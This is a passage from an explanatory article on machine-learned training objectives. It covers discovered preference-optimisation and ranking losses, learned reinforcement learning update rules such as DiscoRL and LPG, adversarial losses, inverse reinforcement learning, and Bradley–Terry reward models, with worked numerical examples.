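It nevertheless trained good models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of single-turn prompts, the DiscoPOP model's responses beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so this difference alone could be due to chance. With a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, the figures were 14.8% and 12.8%, but a publicly released model trained with DPO reached 14.7%. The gain was clearest when each model was compared with the one it started from. DiscoPOP won 65.2% of these comparisons after the length correction, and DPO won 63.3%.

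### Winners in the search and winners on new data

Of the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues list, DiscoPOP had the sixth-highest score in the search, 7.92 on MT-Bench. The top loss scored 7.98 but won only 10.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, fewer than DPO won. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP because it did consistently well on the later tests, so those tests are no longer an entirely independent check on it.

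The MT-Bench scores were probably too noisy to rank the candidates. DPO scored 7.89 in Lu and colleagues' run, while the publicly released DPO model scored 7.81. Both models were trained with the same loss, yet the gap between their scores is almost as large as the gap between DPO and the winner. If 100 losses were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, we would still expect the best score to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

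*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) measured this effect directly. A language model rewrote the loss for a program that ranks hotels in search results, and scores improved steadily on the small dataset that the search used to choose winners. On about 60,000 new queries, the best loss beat its own starting point by 0.0002 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Random search did at least as well, and ordinary tuning of the standard program beat both. Most single components of the discovered losses contributed less than 0.005, but the margin of error in the search's scores was at least 0.007. Using a larger test set in the search halved the noise and tripled the gain that carried over to new queries. When the same system could also change the input features and the models, where larger improvements were possible, most of its gains carried over.

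One remedy is to search for the loss on different data from the data used to evaluate it. The method in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) learns its loss on simulated robots, then applies it to language models. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a benchmark generator with this separation built in. An AI agent designs part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss, using one group of datasets, and DiscoGen tests the design on datasets the agent has never seen.

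Goldie and colleagues tested agents built on three open-weight models from 2025 and rated them by paired comparisons, as in chess. Counting only runs that produced working code, the best agent was rated 31 points below the standard algorithms on the datasets it had worked with and 155 points below on new ones. Those gaps give the standard algorithms expected scores of 54% and 71% against the agent. The ratings cover optimisers, network designs and other components as well as losses, and stronger agents have appeared since.

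Some discoveries transferred well. Goldie and colleagues print one loss for language modelling in full. It subtracts 0.1 from the raw score of the right token, multiplies all the scores by ten, and applies cross-entropy with 5% label smoothing. It then adds 0.01 times the entropy of the learner's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are. Because of the subtraction, the right token must outscore the others by a margin. Goldie and colleagues point out that the smoothing discourages certainty while the entropy term encourages it.

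We can work out from the formula whether this loss makes a model overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, one of which comes next 70% of the time. Without the margin, the smoothing would lower the loss-minimizing probability for that token to 0.69. With the margin, the multiplied scores should give it a probability of about 0.80, so the loss produces overconfidence, and the entropy term has little effect.

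That loss was not the best on the datasets used for the search, but it scored near the top on both those and the new datasets. Goldie and colleagues note that the algorithms that did best on the search datasets generally did not transfer well to the new ones.

### A loss evolved on invented predictions

Another way to avoid fitting a loss to a particular dataset is to use no real data at all. Meng and Pei (2026) do this with Evolutionary Dynamic Loss in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*. Their loss is a small network with about 870 parameters rather than a formula, but it is also found by evolutionary search and then frozen.

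The search generates random labels and random lists of ten probabilities, with extra examples of extreme confidence and of near ties. It defines the error of a prediction as 1 minus the probability on the right category. For each pair of predictions, let Δ be the loss on the one with the larger error minus the loss on the other. The search minimises the average of

ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

which is small when the worse prediction gets a much larger loss. Six candidate networks compete for 80 generations. The best two survive each time, and mutated copies replace the rest.

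On CIFAR-10, ResNet8 reached 91.1% accuracy with the frozen loss, compared with 87.6% with cross-entropy. The gain was smaller for larger networks. ResNet20 reached 93.4% with the frozen loss and 91.3% with cross-entropy, and ResNet32 reached 93.9% and 92.5%.

The ranking rule can't explain these gains, because cross-entropy already satisfies it. Its loss, −ln p, always rises as p, the probability on the right category, falls. Absolute error also satisfies the rule, even though it rewards false certainty. The rule compares single predictions with single labels, so it doesn't take the true probability into account.

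The rule can exclude a proper loss, such as the Brier score. Suppose one prediction gives the right category a probability of 0.40 and puts the other 0.60 on a single wrong category. Another gives the right category 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong ones. The second has the larger error by Meng and Pei's definition but the smaller Brier score, 0.47 against 0.72. Baikal also breaks the rule, because it rises again when the learner becomes too confident.

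Besides the right order, the search rewards large differences. Multiplying a correctly ordered loss by 100 makes every Δ a hundred times larger and brings the average close to zero. Meng and Pei started training with a step size of 0.01 for both cross-entropy and their own loss, so a larger effective step could account for some of the improvement. Following the rule is evidently not enough to make a good loss. They also trained a loss network on the same rule by gradient descent, and although it ranked the invented predictions well, it reached only 92.3% with ResNet32, slightly less than cross-entropy.

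### What people can check by reading

The easiest thing to check about a loss formula is which prediction minimises it, but this requires the formula's coefficients. Raymond and colleagues omit them from their list of discovered formulas to make it easier to read. Without φ₁, the formula analysed above looks like a rescaled cross-entropy, and readers can't tell whether it stops rewarding confidence at 0.8 or at 0.99.

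Reading a formula can also reveal that the loss changes the task. One of EvoMAL's formulas for predicting quantities is (ŷ − min(max(y, −1), 1))². It is squared error, except that it treats any right answer above 1 as 1 and any below −1 as −1. This limits the influence of extreme values in the data, but a learner trained to predict house prices would minimize its loss by never predicting a price above the cap, even for houses worth more. An engineer can spot this in seconds and decide whether it is acceptable.

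Researchers can also test what each part of a formula contributes. Patel and Patel removed the components of their best ranking loss one at a time, which took five test runs, and learned more from this than from further searching. They found that one component, a weight that changed with each query, was harmful, and replacing it with a constant improved all three of their measures.

But a formula doesn't show how well a particular network will learn from it. Raymond and colleagues tested a popular explanation for why learned losses help, which is that they lead networks to flatter minima, where small changes in the parameters matter less. They found flatter minima with AllCNN-C and sharper ones with AlexNet, though EvoMAL had improved both networks. DiscoPOP's formula also doesn't show which qualities earned responses high grades from GPT-4. Finding out whether the search favoured accurate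 answers or merely long ones requires reading the responses.

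## The case for learning the whole update rule in reinforcement learning

DiscoPOP's search changed one formula and kept the rest of training fixed. Reinforcement learning has more parts that a machine could design, because the algorithm also has to work out which earlier actions contributed to a reward. In actor-critic methods, people chose the return as the critic's prediction target, but another target might work better.

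In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that machines should make this choice too. They present DiscoRL, a learned rule that determines both what an agent (the program that acts in the environment) predicts and how it learns from reward. They argue that AI has advanced by replacing hand-made components with learned ones, while people still design reinforcement learning algorithms by laborious trial and error. That history makes the idea plausible, but a learned rule has to compete with rules that researchers have refined for decades, in environments it was not trained on.

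### A loss evolved over whole training runs

An early attempt, *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018), learned a loss for simulated robots. The loss is a small network that takes the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, including its observations and actions. The agent changes its policy by gradient descent on the network's output.

The outer loop looks only at the return after training has finished. This return is not an explicit function of the loss's parameters φ, so Houthooft and colleagues used evolution strategies instead of backpropagation. In each round they made 64 random changes to the loss, trained four new agents with each changed version, and updated φ by

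φ′ = φ + (η/64σ) Σ Fᵥεᵥ

Here εᵥ is the direction of a random change, σ is its size, η is the outer step size, and Fᵥ is the average final return of the four agents (in practice, a rank based on it). Directions that produced better agents therefore count for more. Over 5,000 rounds, the method trains 1.28 million agents. For a one-legged hopping robot, each agent trained for about 8,200 steps, so learning the loss took roughly ten billion steps of experience. The learned loss can then train a new hopper in about 8,200 steps.

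On robots with randomly varied bodies and physics, the learned loss trained agents faster than PPO and to higher returns. The comparison somewhat favours the learned loss, because Houthooft and colleagues tuned PPO only moderately and concede that methods like it struggle with the small batches used here. More strikingly, a loss evolved only on targets to a four-legged robot's right still trained new robots to reach targets on the left, whereas MAML's learned starting parameters sent the robot the wrong way.

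As Wu and colleagues would predict, the loss also did badly in runs longer than those it was evolved for. Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss for runs of 128 policy updates, and when they let training continue to 1,536 updates, performance declined and then collapsed. Starting every inner run from a policy trained in an earlier run fixed this.

### Learning what to predict

*Evolved Policy Gradients* learned how to update the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) also learned what the agent should predict. Its rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

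In every state, an LPG agent outputs its action probabilities and a vector y of 30 numbers that add up to one. Nobody specifies what these numbers stand for. The rule itself is a network that works backwards through a short stretch of experience. For each step, it takes the reward, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, the predictions for the current and the next state, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent moves its parameters in the direction

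π̂ ∇ln π(a|s) − c ∇KL(y‖ŷ)

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves the agent's prediction towards its target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The rule never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so it can train agents for games with different screens and controls.

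To see how an arbitrary vector y can become useful, suppose an agent's first move sends it down one of two 100-step corridors, and only one has a reward at its end. The rule processes 20 steps at a time, so it cannot connect the reward to the first move directly. But it can set a distinctive target for y in the 20 states before the reward. On the next visit, it can use the predictions in those states to set targets for the 20 states before them. After about five visits, the distinctive predictions reach the first move, where the rule can use them to set π̂. Learning a prediction from a later prediction is called bootstrapping. The outer loop favours rules that bootstrap because their agents collect more reward.

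Oh and colleagues trained a separate small network to recover the true expected returns from y alone, and it did almost as well as one that started from a conventional value estimate. It also recovered returns for lower discount factors, which a single value estimate could not supply. The rule did much worse when they gave it a conventional critic instead of having it learn what to predict. LPG's predictions converged in the tests, but LPG has no guarantee of convergence, whereas conventional methods provably converge in simple settings.

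Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy problems, mostly small grids in which the agent collects objects. LPG beat A2C, a standard actor-critic method, on most of them. The researchers then used the same rule to train agents on Atari video games, which were not part of its training, and the agents outscored humans on 14 games. A2C still did better on Atari overall. LPG's performance on Atari improved with more toy problems in training, and problems with long-delayed rewards helped most.

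### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL uses this design at a much larger scale. The agent outputs a policy and a set of predictions without preset meanings. What Oh and colleagues call the meta-network receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and returns a target for each output. It has about 754,000 parameters, a count taken from *disco-torch*, a community version of the released code. DiscoRL retains some conventional ideas, since the network also produces value predictions, according to Luo and Li (2026) in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*.

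The agent then moves its outputs towards the targets by reducing the KL divergence between them. Suppose it currently goes left with probability 0.5, and the target is 0.6. If the divergence is measured from the target, its gradient with respect to the raw score for left is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, as with cross-entropy, so the agent becomes more likely to go left. The KL divergence is a fixed formula, and DiscoRL learns the targets that go into it.

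The meta-network is random at first, and so are its targets. A large population of agents trains on them, each in its own environment. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents perform and works backwards through their updates to find how each meta-network parameter affected the result. It averages these gradients over the population, so it keeps only changes that help across many environments. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that each agent trains for between 20 and 200 million steps before a new one replaces it. After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed and trains new agents from scratch.

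### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues first discovered a rule on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and named it Disco57. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 on these games, beating earlier hand-designed rules. An interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. On the usual Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player, so a typical agent's lead over random play was about 14 times the human's.

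These agents were new, but they played the same Atari games used to discover the rule, which may have fitted Atari in particular. The results on other benchmarks are therefore more important. Oh and colleagues also used Disco57 to train agents on ProcGen, whose game levels are generated at random, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added these two collections to the training set, for a total of 103 environments, and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which was used in discovery. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it.

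Disco103 was the stronger rule, and Oh and colleagues found that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience. This finding is the most important part of their case because, if it continues to hold, people could improve learning algorithms by adding environments and computing power, without devising a better algorithm themselves.

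Both took a lot of computation to discover, though. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps on each game, or 34 billion in total. As with the earlier meta-critic, this much computation is worthwhile only if many people reuse the result, which they can do because the code and Disco103's parameters are public.

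Oh and colleagues found that the unlabelled predictions carried information about events a moderate distance into the future, including large rewards and how spread out the agent's action probabilities would be. A conventional critic's estimate of the return doesn't distinguish one large upcoming reward from several small ones, and it carries no information about how spread out those probabilities will be.

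### Tests by other researchers

*disco-torch* reproduces the released rule in another programming framework and matches the original on Catch, a very simple game. This confirms that the rule can be copied but doesn't test the claims about harder games.

Gaspard's experiment is more informative. It compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known hand-designed method that learns to estimate the future reward from each action. Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure on a small budget, using 16 games made from random neural networks, and called the resulting rule GREMLIN. The table shows average scores on six games designed by people, with five agents per method.

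| Game | GREMLIN before discovery | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. On Breakout it barely beat a random rule. But Gaspard trained small networks for 4 million steps, using the console's memory as input instead of the picture. Oh and colleagues trained large image networks for 200 million steps, so Gaspard's results don't refute the original scores. They do suggest that someone with a small agent and a short training run should not expect Disco103 to replace a standard method.

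After 225 million steps of discovery, less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, GREMLIN improved on its random starting point in all 26 games that Gaspard tried, but it did worse than DQN in most of them. There was only one discovery run, so we can't tell whether more training would close the gap.

Luo and Li used Disco103, which was discovered in single-agent environments, in settings where several agents learn at once. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07 during training. But when they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the improvement had come from the partner. Disco103 did better in a cooperative cooking game, where its agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, scored 18.49 with their own partners but 2.99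 with unfamiliar ones. The two systems also differ in their networks and in how they reuse old experience, so the update rule may not account for the whole difference.

### Searching only among rules with a guarantee

DiscoRL's meta-network can represent a huge range of rules, including useless ones. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the automated search to a family of rules that provably work.

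The family includes PPO, which takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. Let r be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. Let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much more return it brings than the policy's average from the same situation. Maximising rA makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but the estimates of A become unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that produced them. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move r further than a set distance from 1. The more general objective is the average of

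rA − f(r, A)

where f is called the drift function. An earlier theory, mirror learning, proves that the return never falls from one update to the next and that the policy converges to the best one, provided that f is never negative and that both f and its slope are zero at r = 1. The proof assumes that each update finds the exact maximum. Real training only approximates it with a few gradient steps on a sample.

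Lu and colleagues made f a small network with 128 hidden units. All its inputs, such as 1 − r and A ln r, are zero at r = 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its output there is also zero. A final step subtracts 0.000001 and replaces negative values with zero, so f meets the conditions whatever its parameters are. They started the network close to PPO's drift function and improved it with evolution strategies on a single task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and named the result Learnt Policy Optimisation. A version that started from random parameters did much worse.

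They then plotted the slopes of the learned objective, identified two features that seemed to matter, and wrote a formula with the same features:

f = max(0, u − 2 tanh(u/2)), with u = (r − 1)A, if A is zero or positive

f = max(0, v − 0.6 tanh(v/0.6)), with v = A ln r, if A is negative

This formula is Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO, an abbreviation it shares with the unrelated direct preference optimisation). Its effect can be seen in the slope of rA − f with respect to r, which is A/cosh²(u/2) for a good action with r above 1. Once an action has doubled in probability, the slope is 0.79 if its advantage is 1 but only 0.28 if its advantage is 4. The rule therefore gives a weaker push towards making the action even more likely when it looks extremely good, which makes sense because a very high estimate may be an error by the critic.

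For a bad action with an advantage of −1, the slope changes sign when r falls to about 0.56. Below that, the objective pushes the action's probability back up, whereas PPO only stops pushing it down. The agent keeps trying actions that look poor, and Lu and colleagues found that its choices stayed more varied throughout training than PPO's.

Both the network and the formula beat PPO on most of the simulated robots, although the search had used only Ant. They also worked on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Lu and colleagues kept the settings chosen for PPO, so poor tuning of the baseline probably doesn't explain the gain. The gain also can't come from multiplying the loss by a constant, because the conditions on f force the slope at r = 1 to be A, the same as PPO's. Lu and colleagues warn that the rule might fit details of the PPO program they built on.

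This achieves less than DiscoRL, since people still decided that the agent should predict advantages and that the policy should change through r. But the result is two lines of code that engineers can analyse by hand.

### Comparing the ways to search

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of discovering parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm: training a network directly, mostly with evolution strategies; training a second network to imitate the first (distillation); fitting a formula to the first network's outputs; and asking OpenAI's o3-mini to propose code. The table gives the overall ratings.

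| Method | Extra experience needed | Discovery time | Speed in use | Readability | Copes with complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Imitate it with a network of the same size | None | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Imitate it with a smaller network | None | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
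| Ask a language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

No method performed best everywhere. For the drift function of Lu and colleagues, o3-mini's proposals did worst in the environments used for the search and best in new ones. The proposals stayed close to PPO, which already works in many settings. But o3-mini failed badly on OPEN, a learned update rule with about 20 inputs. Many of its proposals crashed, and the rest made poor use of the inputs. Fitting a formula to OPEN also failed. Goldie and colleagues couldn't use o3-mini for LPG, because they had no hand-written rule of that form for it to start from. Instead, they trained another network to imitate LPG's, which improved average transfer from grids to MinAtar.

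These results support DiscoRL's choice of a network for a rule with many inputs and no hand-written rule to start from. They also suggest that for a simple component, using a language model requires less compute and produces something people can read. But Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, and they tuned settings such as the step size separately in each environment for the language model's rules. Language models have also improved a great deal since o3-mini, so newer ones may not fail on OPEN as it did. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) studies combining evolution with language models.

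### People still supply the reward

In all these systems, the learned rule determines how an agent pursues a reward, and people decide what earns one. In DiscoRL, the reward typically comes from the game. The meta-network receives it at every step, and the outer loop evaluates the meta-network by how much reward the agents collect. If a racing game gives points for hitting targets along the track instead of finishing, a better update rule will produce an agent that hits targets sooner, but it won't make the agent finish the race.

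GREMLIN shows that learning an update rule is separate from choosing what to reward. In its training games, random networks determine which actions and states are rewarded, so nobody wanted the outcomes its agents learned to reach. Yet the rule discovered on these games captured something general about pursuing rewards, because it also improved agents in LunarLander, where the reward is for landing safely. People still designed the family of random games and wrote LunarLander's reward.

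*Evolved Policy Gradients* also relied on a specified reward, even though new agents in several experiments learned without receiving any. The outer loop had used the reward to evolve the loss, so the loss already encoded the goal. When Houthooft and colleagues varied whether the robot should hop forwards or backwards, they had to give the reward to the loss as an input, since nothing else distinguished the two tasks. Learning the reward itself requires another source of information, such as human demonstrations or judgements.

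## The case for learning the objective from examples and human judgements

Most of the methods so far rely on a hand-written measure of success, usually in the outer loop. For many goals, nobody knows how to write one. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of driving, where it is hard to state exactly how a driver should trade off everything that matters. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of having to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), even a robot that only has to put a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function if it works from images.

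But people can drive, and they can usually tell good driving from bad. Supporters of learning the objective therefore infer it from examples or human judgements, which can be samples of the desired output, demonstrations of a task, or comparisons between outputs.

### Telling real samples from generated ones

Goodfellow et al. (2014) trained two networks against each other in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator, the critic in this method, receives either a real or a generated sample and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The discriminator trains on ordinary cross-entropy, and the generator trains to raise D on its own samples.

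Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the best discriminator for any given generator outputs the true probability that a sample is real. Let p_data be how common a particular sample is among the real ones and p_model how common it is among the generated ones, with equal numbers of both. The best output is then

D = p_data / (p_data + p_model)

An image that is three times as common among the real samples as among the generated ones should therefore get D = 0.75.

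This formula shows why adversarial training avoids the blur of squared error. In the earlier example, a program had to fill in a pixel that was equally likely to be black or white, and squared error favoured grey. Grey never occurs there in real pictures, so p_data is zero and the best discriminator gives grey a D of 0. If the generator always outputs black, D for black is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it outputs black half the time and white half the time, D is one half for both, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

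Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best discriminator, the generator minimises

−ln 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_model)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical. In the pixel example, this objective is 0 for constant grey, −0.95 for constant black and −1.39 for the even mixture. The average of the plausible answers, which is the best output under squared error, gets the worst possible value here.

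The proof assumes networks that can represent any function and a discriminator that reaches its best response before each small change to the generator. In practice, training alternates between the two networks. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes generated samples from real ones, and the generator's original loss, ln(1 − D), then gives almost no gradient. With D = 0.01, its slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score is only −0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise ln D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 there.

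They also warn that a generator trained for too long without an update to the discriminator may collapse, producing the same output from many different random inputs. In the pixel example, a discriminator trained on too much generated black will rate white higher. The generator can then do best by always producing white, until the discriminator is updated.

### Discriminators alongside fixed losses

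In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) presented adversarial training as a way to learn a loss, so that engineers could specify a goal as general as "make the output indistinguishable from reality". One of their tasks was to turn a map of labelled regions, such as road and building, into a street photograph. To score the results, they ran an existing recognition network on the generated photographs and measured how many pixels it labelled correctly.

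| Training loss | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Absolute error | 42% |
| Discriminator that receives only the photograph | 22% |
| Discriminator that also receives the label map | 57% |
| Absolute error plus the photograph-only discriminator | 64% |
| Absolute error plus the discriminator with the label map | 66% |
| Real photographs, for comparison | 80% |

With the photograph-only discriminator, the generator produced almost the same picture for every label map, because the loss didn't penalise a mismatch between the picture and the map. Adding absolute error largely fixed this, since it compares each output with the photograph that belongs to its label map.

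The best results came from using a fixed loss for the part of the goal that people could write down and a discriminator for the rest. Absolute error blurs details but gets the overall layout right, so Isola and colleagues applied the discriminator only to small patches. The score was 66% with patches of 70 by 70 pixels and 42% with the whole image.

Discriminators now play a similar role in speeding up diffusion models, which generate a sample by removing noise in many steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes systems for images and video in which a discriminator helps to train a faster model. In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) first used mean squared error to train an audio model to match in one step what a slower copy produced in many. The outputs moved towards an average and lost fine detail. The team then replaced this loss with adversarial training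 on real audio, which restored the detail. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) reports that adversarial training similarly restored visual fidelity that a faster video model had lost.

In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) showed that an adversarial loss can also serve as the entire training objective. They turned a diffusion model into a one-step image generator that outperformed the original model on FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. However, the result depended heavily on the discriminator's design. Their discriminator works on features from a pretrained vision network after a random transformation mixes them. When this transformation stayed fixed throughout training, image quality rose quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, while the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin.

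Li and colleagues then gave the trained discriminator a new random transformation, and the margin fell from about 5 to about 0. The discriminator had learned differences visible only through one mixture of features. Drawing a new transformation every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. A fixed loss can't develop this fault, because its formula doesn't adapt to the learner.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

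For a task such as driving, the examples are usually demonstrations by an expert. A learner could copy them, but it may then fail in situations the expert never met. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, so that the learner can work out what to do in those situations. According to The Gradient, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

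Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), also identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a flat has a hall, a kitchen and a study in a row. At each step the owner can stay where she is or move to a neighbouring room, and whenever we watch her, she walks towards the study and stays there. Suppose also that each room gives a fixed reward per step and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a room is then its reward plus 0.9 times the value of the room she is in next.

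| Reward per step (hall, kitchen, study) | Value (hall, kitchen, study) | Best behaviour if the study is locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1, 9, 10 | Either room |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 8.55, 9.5, 10 | Stay in the kitchen |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 8.6, 9, 10 | Stay in the hall |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Either room |

In every row, each step she takes leads to a room at least as valuable as any other she could choose, so all four rewards explain her behaviour perfectly. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. More demonstrations of the same walk wouldn't show which reward is right, but the robot's behaviour would depend on which one it had learned. If the study were locked, a robot that had learned the second reward would wait in the kitchen, and one that had learned the third would wait in the hall.

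Ng and Russell suggested rules for choosing among the candidates. One favours rewards under which the demonstrated actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, with a limit on the size of any reward. Another penalises large rewards, which tends to leave most of them at zero. In the flat, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a moderate penalty, these rules select the first row because they favour simple explanations. That explanation could still be wrong, since the owner may in fact like her kitchen.

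Not all of this ambiguity matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that it is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Potential shaping is one such case. Give every state s a credit Φ(s), and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole route, the credits cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, which no later action can change. The best behaviour is therefore the same with or without the credits. The difference between the kitchen and the hall is harmless while the study stays open, but it matters when the study is locked.

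Watching the owner on a day when she can't get into the study would settle the question. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that when an expert's choices are partly random, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

Mistakes can also be informative. In a common model, people choose an action more often the better it is. In one version, the owner would walk on from the hall 69% of the time under the first reward but only 59% of the time under the third, so enough observations would distinguish the two rewards. But this requires an accurate model of how people make mistakes. If she paused in the hall to tie her shoes, the method would wrongly infer that she liked being there.

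A learner can sometimes do as well as an expert without knowing the exact reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. A learner that matches the expert's average total for every feature earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. But someone still has to list the right features, and a learner that matches the expert's totals does no better than the expert.

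### Fitting scores to comparisons

Examples are a poor guide when their quality varies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of people, which a language model should know about but shouldn't repeat in half of its answers on the subject. People can often recognise the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written either, and Rafailov and colleagues note that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

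The usual procedure starts with a language model that has already trained on good example responses. It writes two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses the better one. The reward model is often a copy of the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, r. To connect scores with choices, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at

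P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the reward model gives two responses scores of 1 and 0, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The training loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the person's choice. If the person prefers the first response, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient 2.7 times as large. When 73% of people choose the first response, the two effects balance at a gap of 1.

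The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 101 and 100 predict the same choices as 1 and 0, so comparisons can't show whether both responses are good or both are terrible. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. This ambiguity is harmless for training, but it would mislead anyone who used the scores to compare answers to different prompts.

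Using the formula also means making assumptions about people's preferences. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score gap is 1, so the gaps add up to 2 and the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. If most people actually prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three results. When people split evenly between two responses, the model gives both the same score, whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

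### Training a policy on the learned score

The language model, now the policy π, then trains to raise

average r − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The reward model has seen only responses from the starting model, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps responses varied, where the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

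Words are discrete, so the gradient can't pass from the score back through the text as it can through an image. Developers therefore commonly use reinforcement learning, often PPO, and subtract β(ln π − ln π_ref) from the score of each response. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of a response has risen from −40 to −30, the penalty is 1, so a response with a score of 2 has a net reward of 1.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

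π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and the starting model gives the higher-scoring one with probability 0.2. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. A small β therefore turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, whether or not the score is accurate enough to justify it.

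### Folding the reward model into the loss

We can also read the formula for the best policy backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

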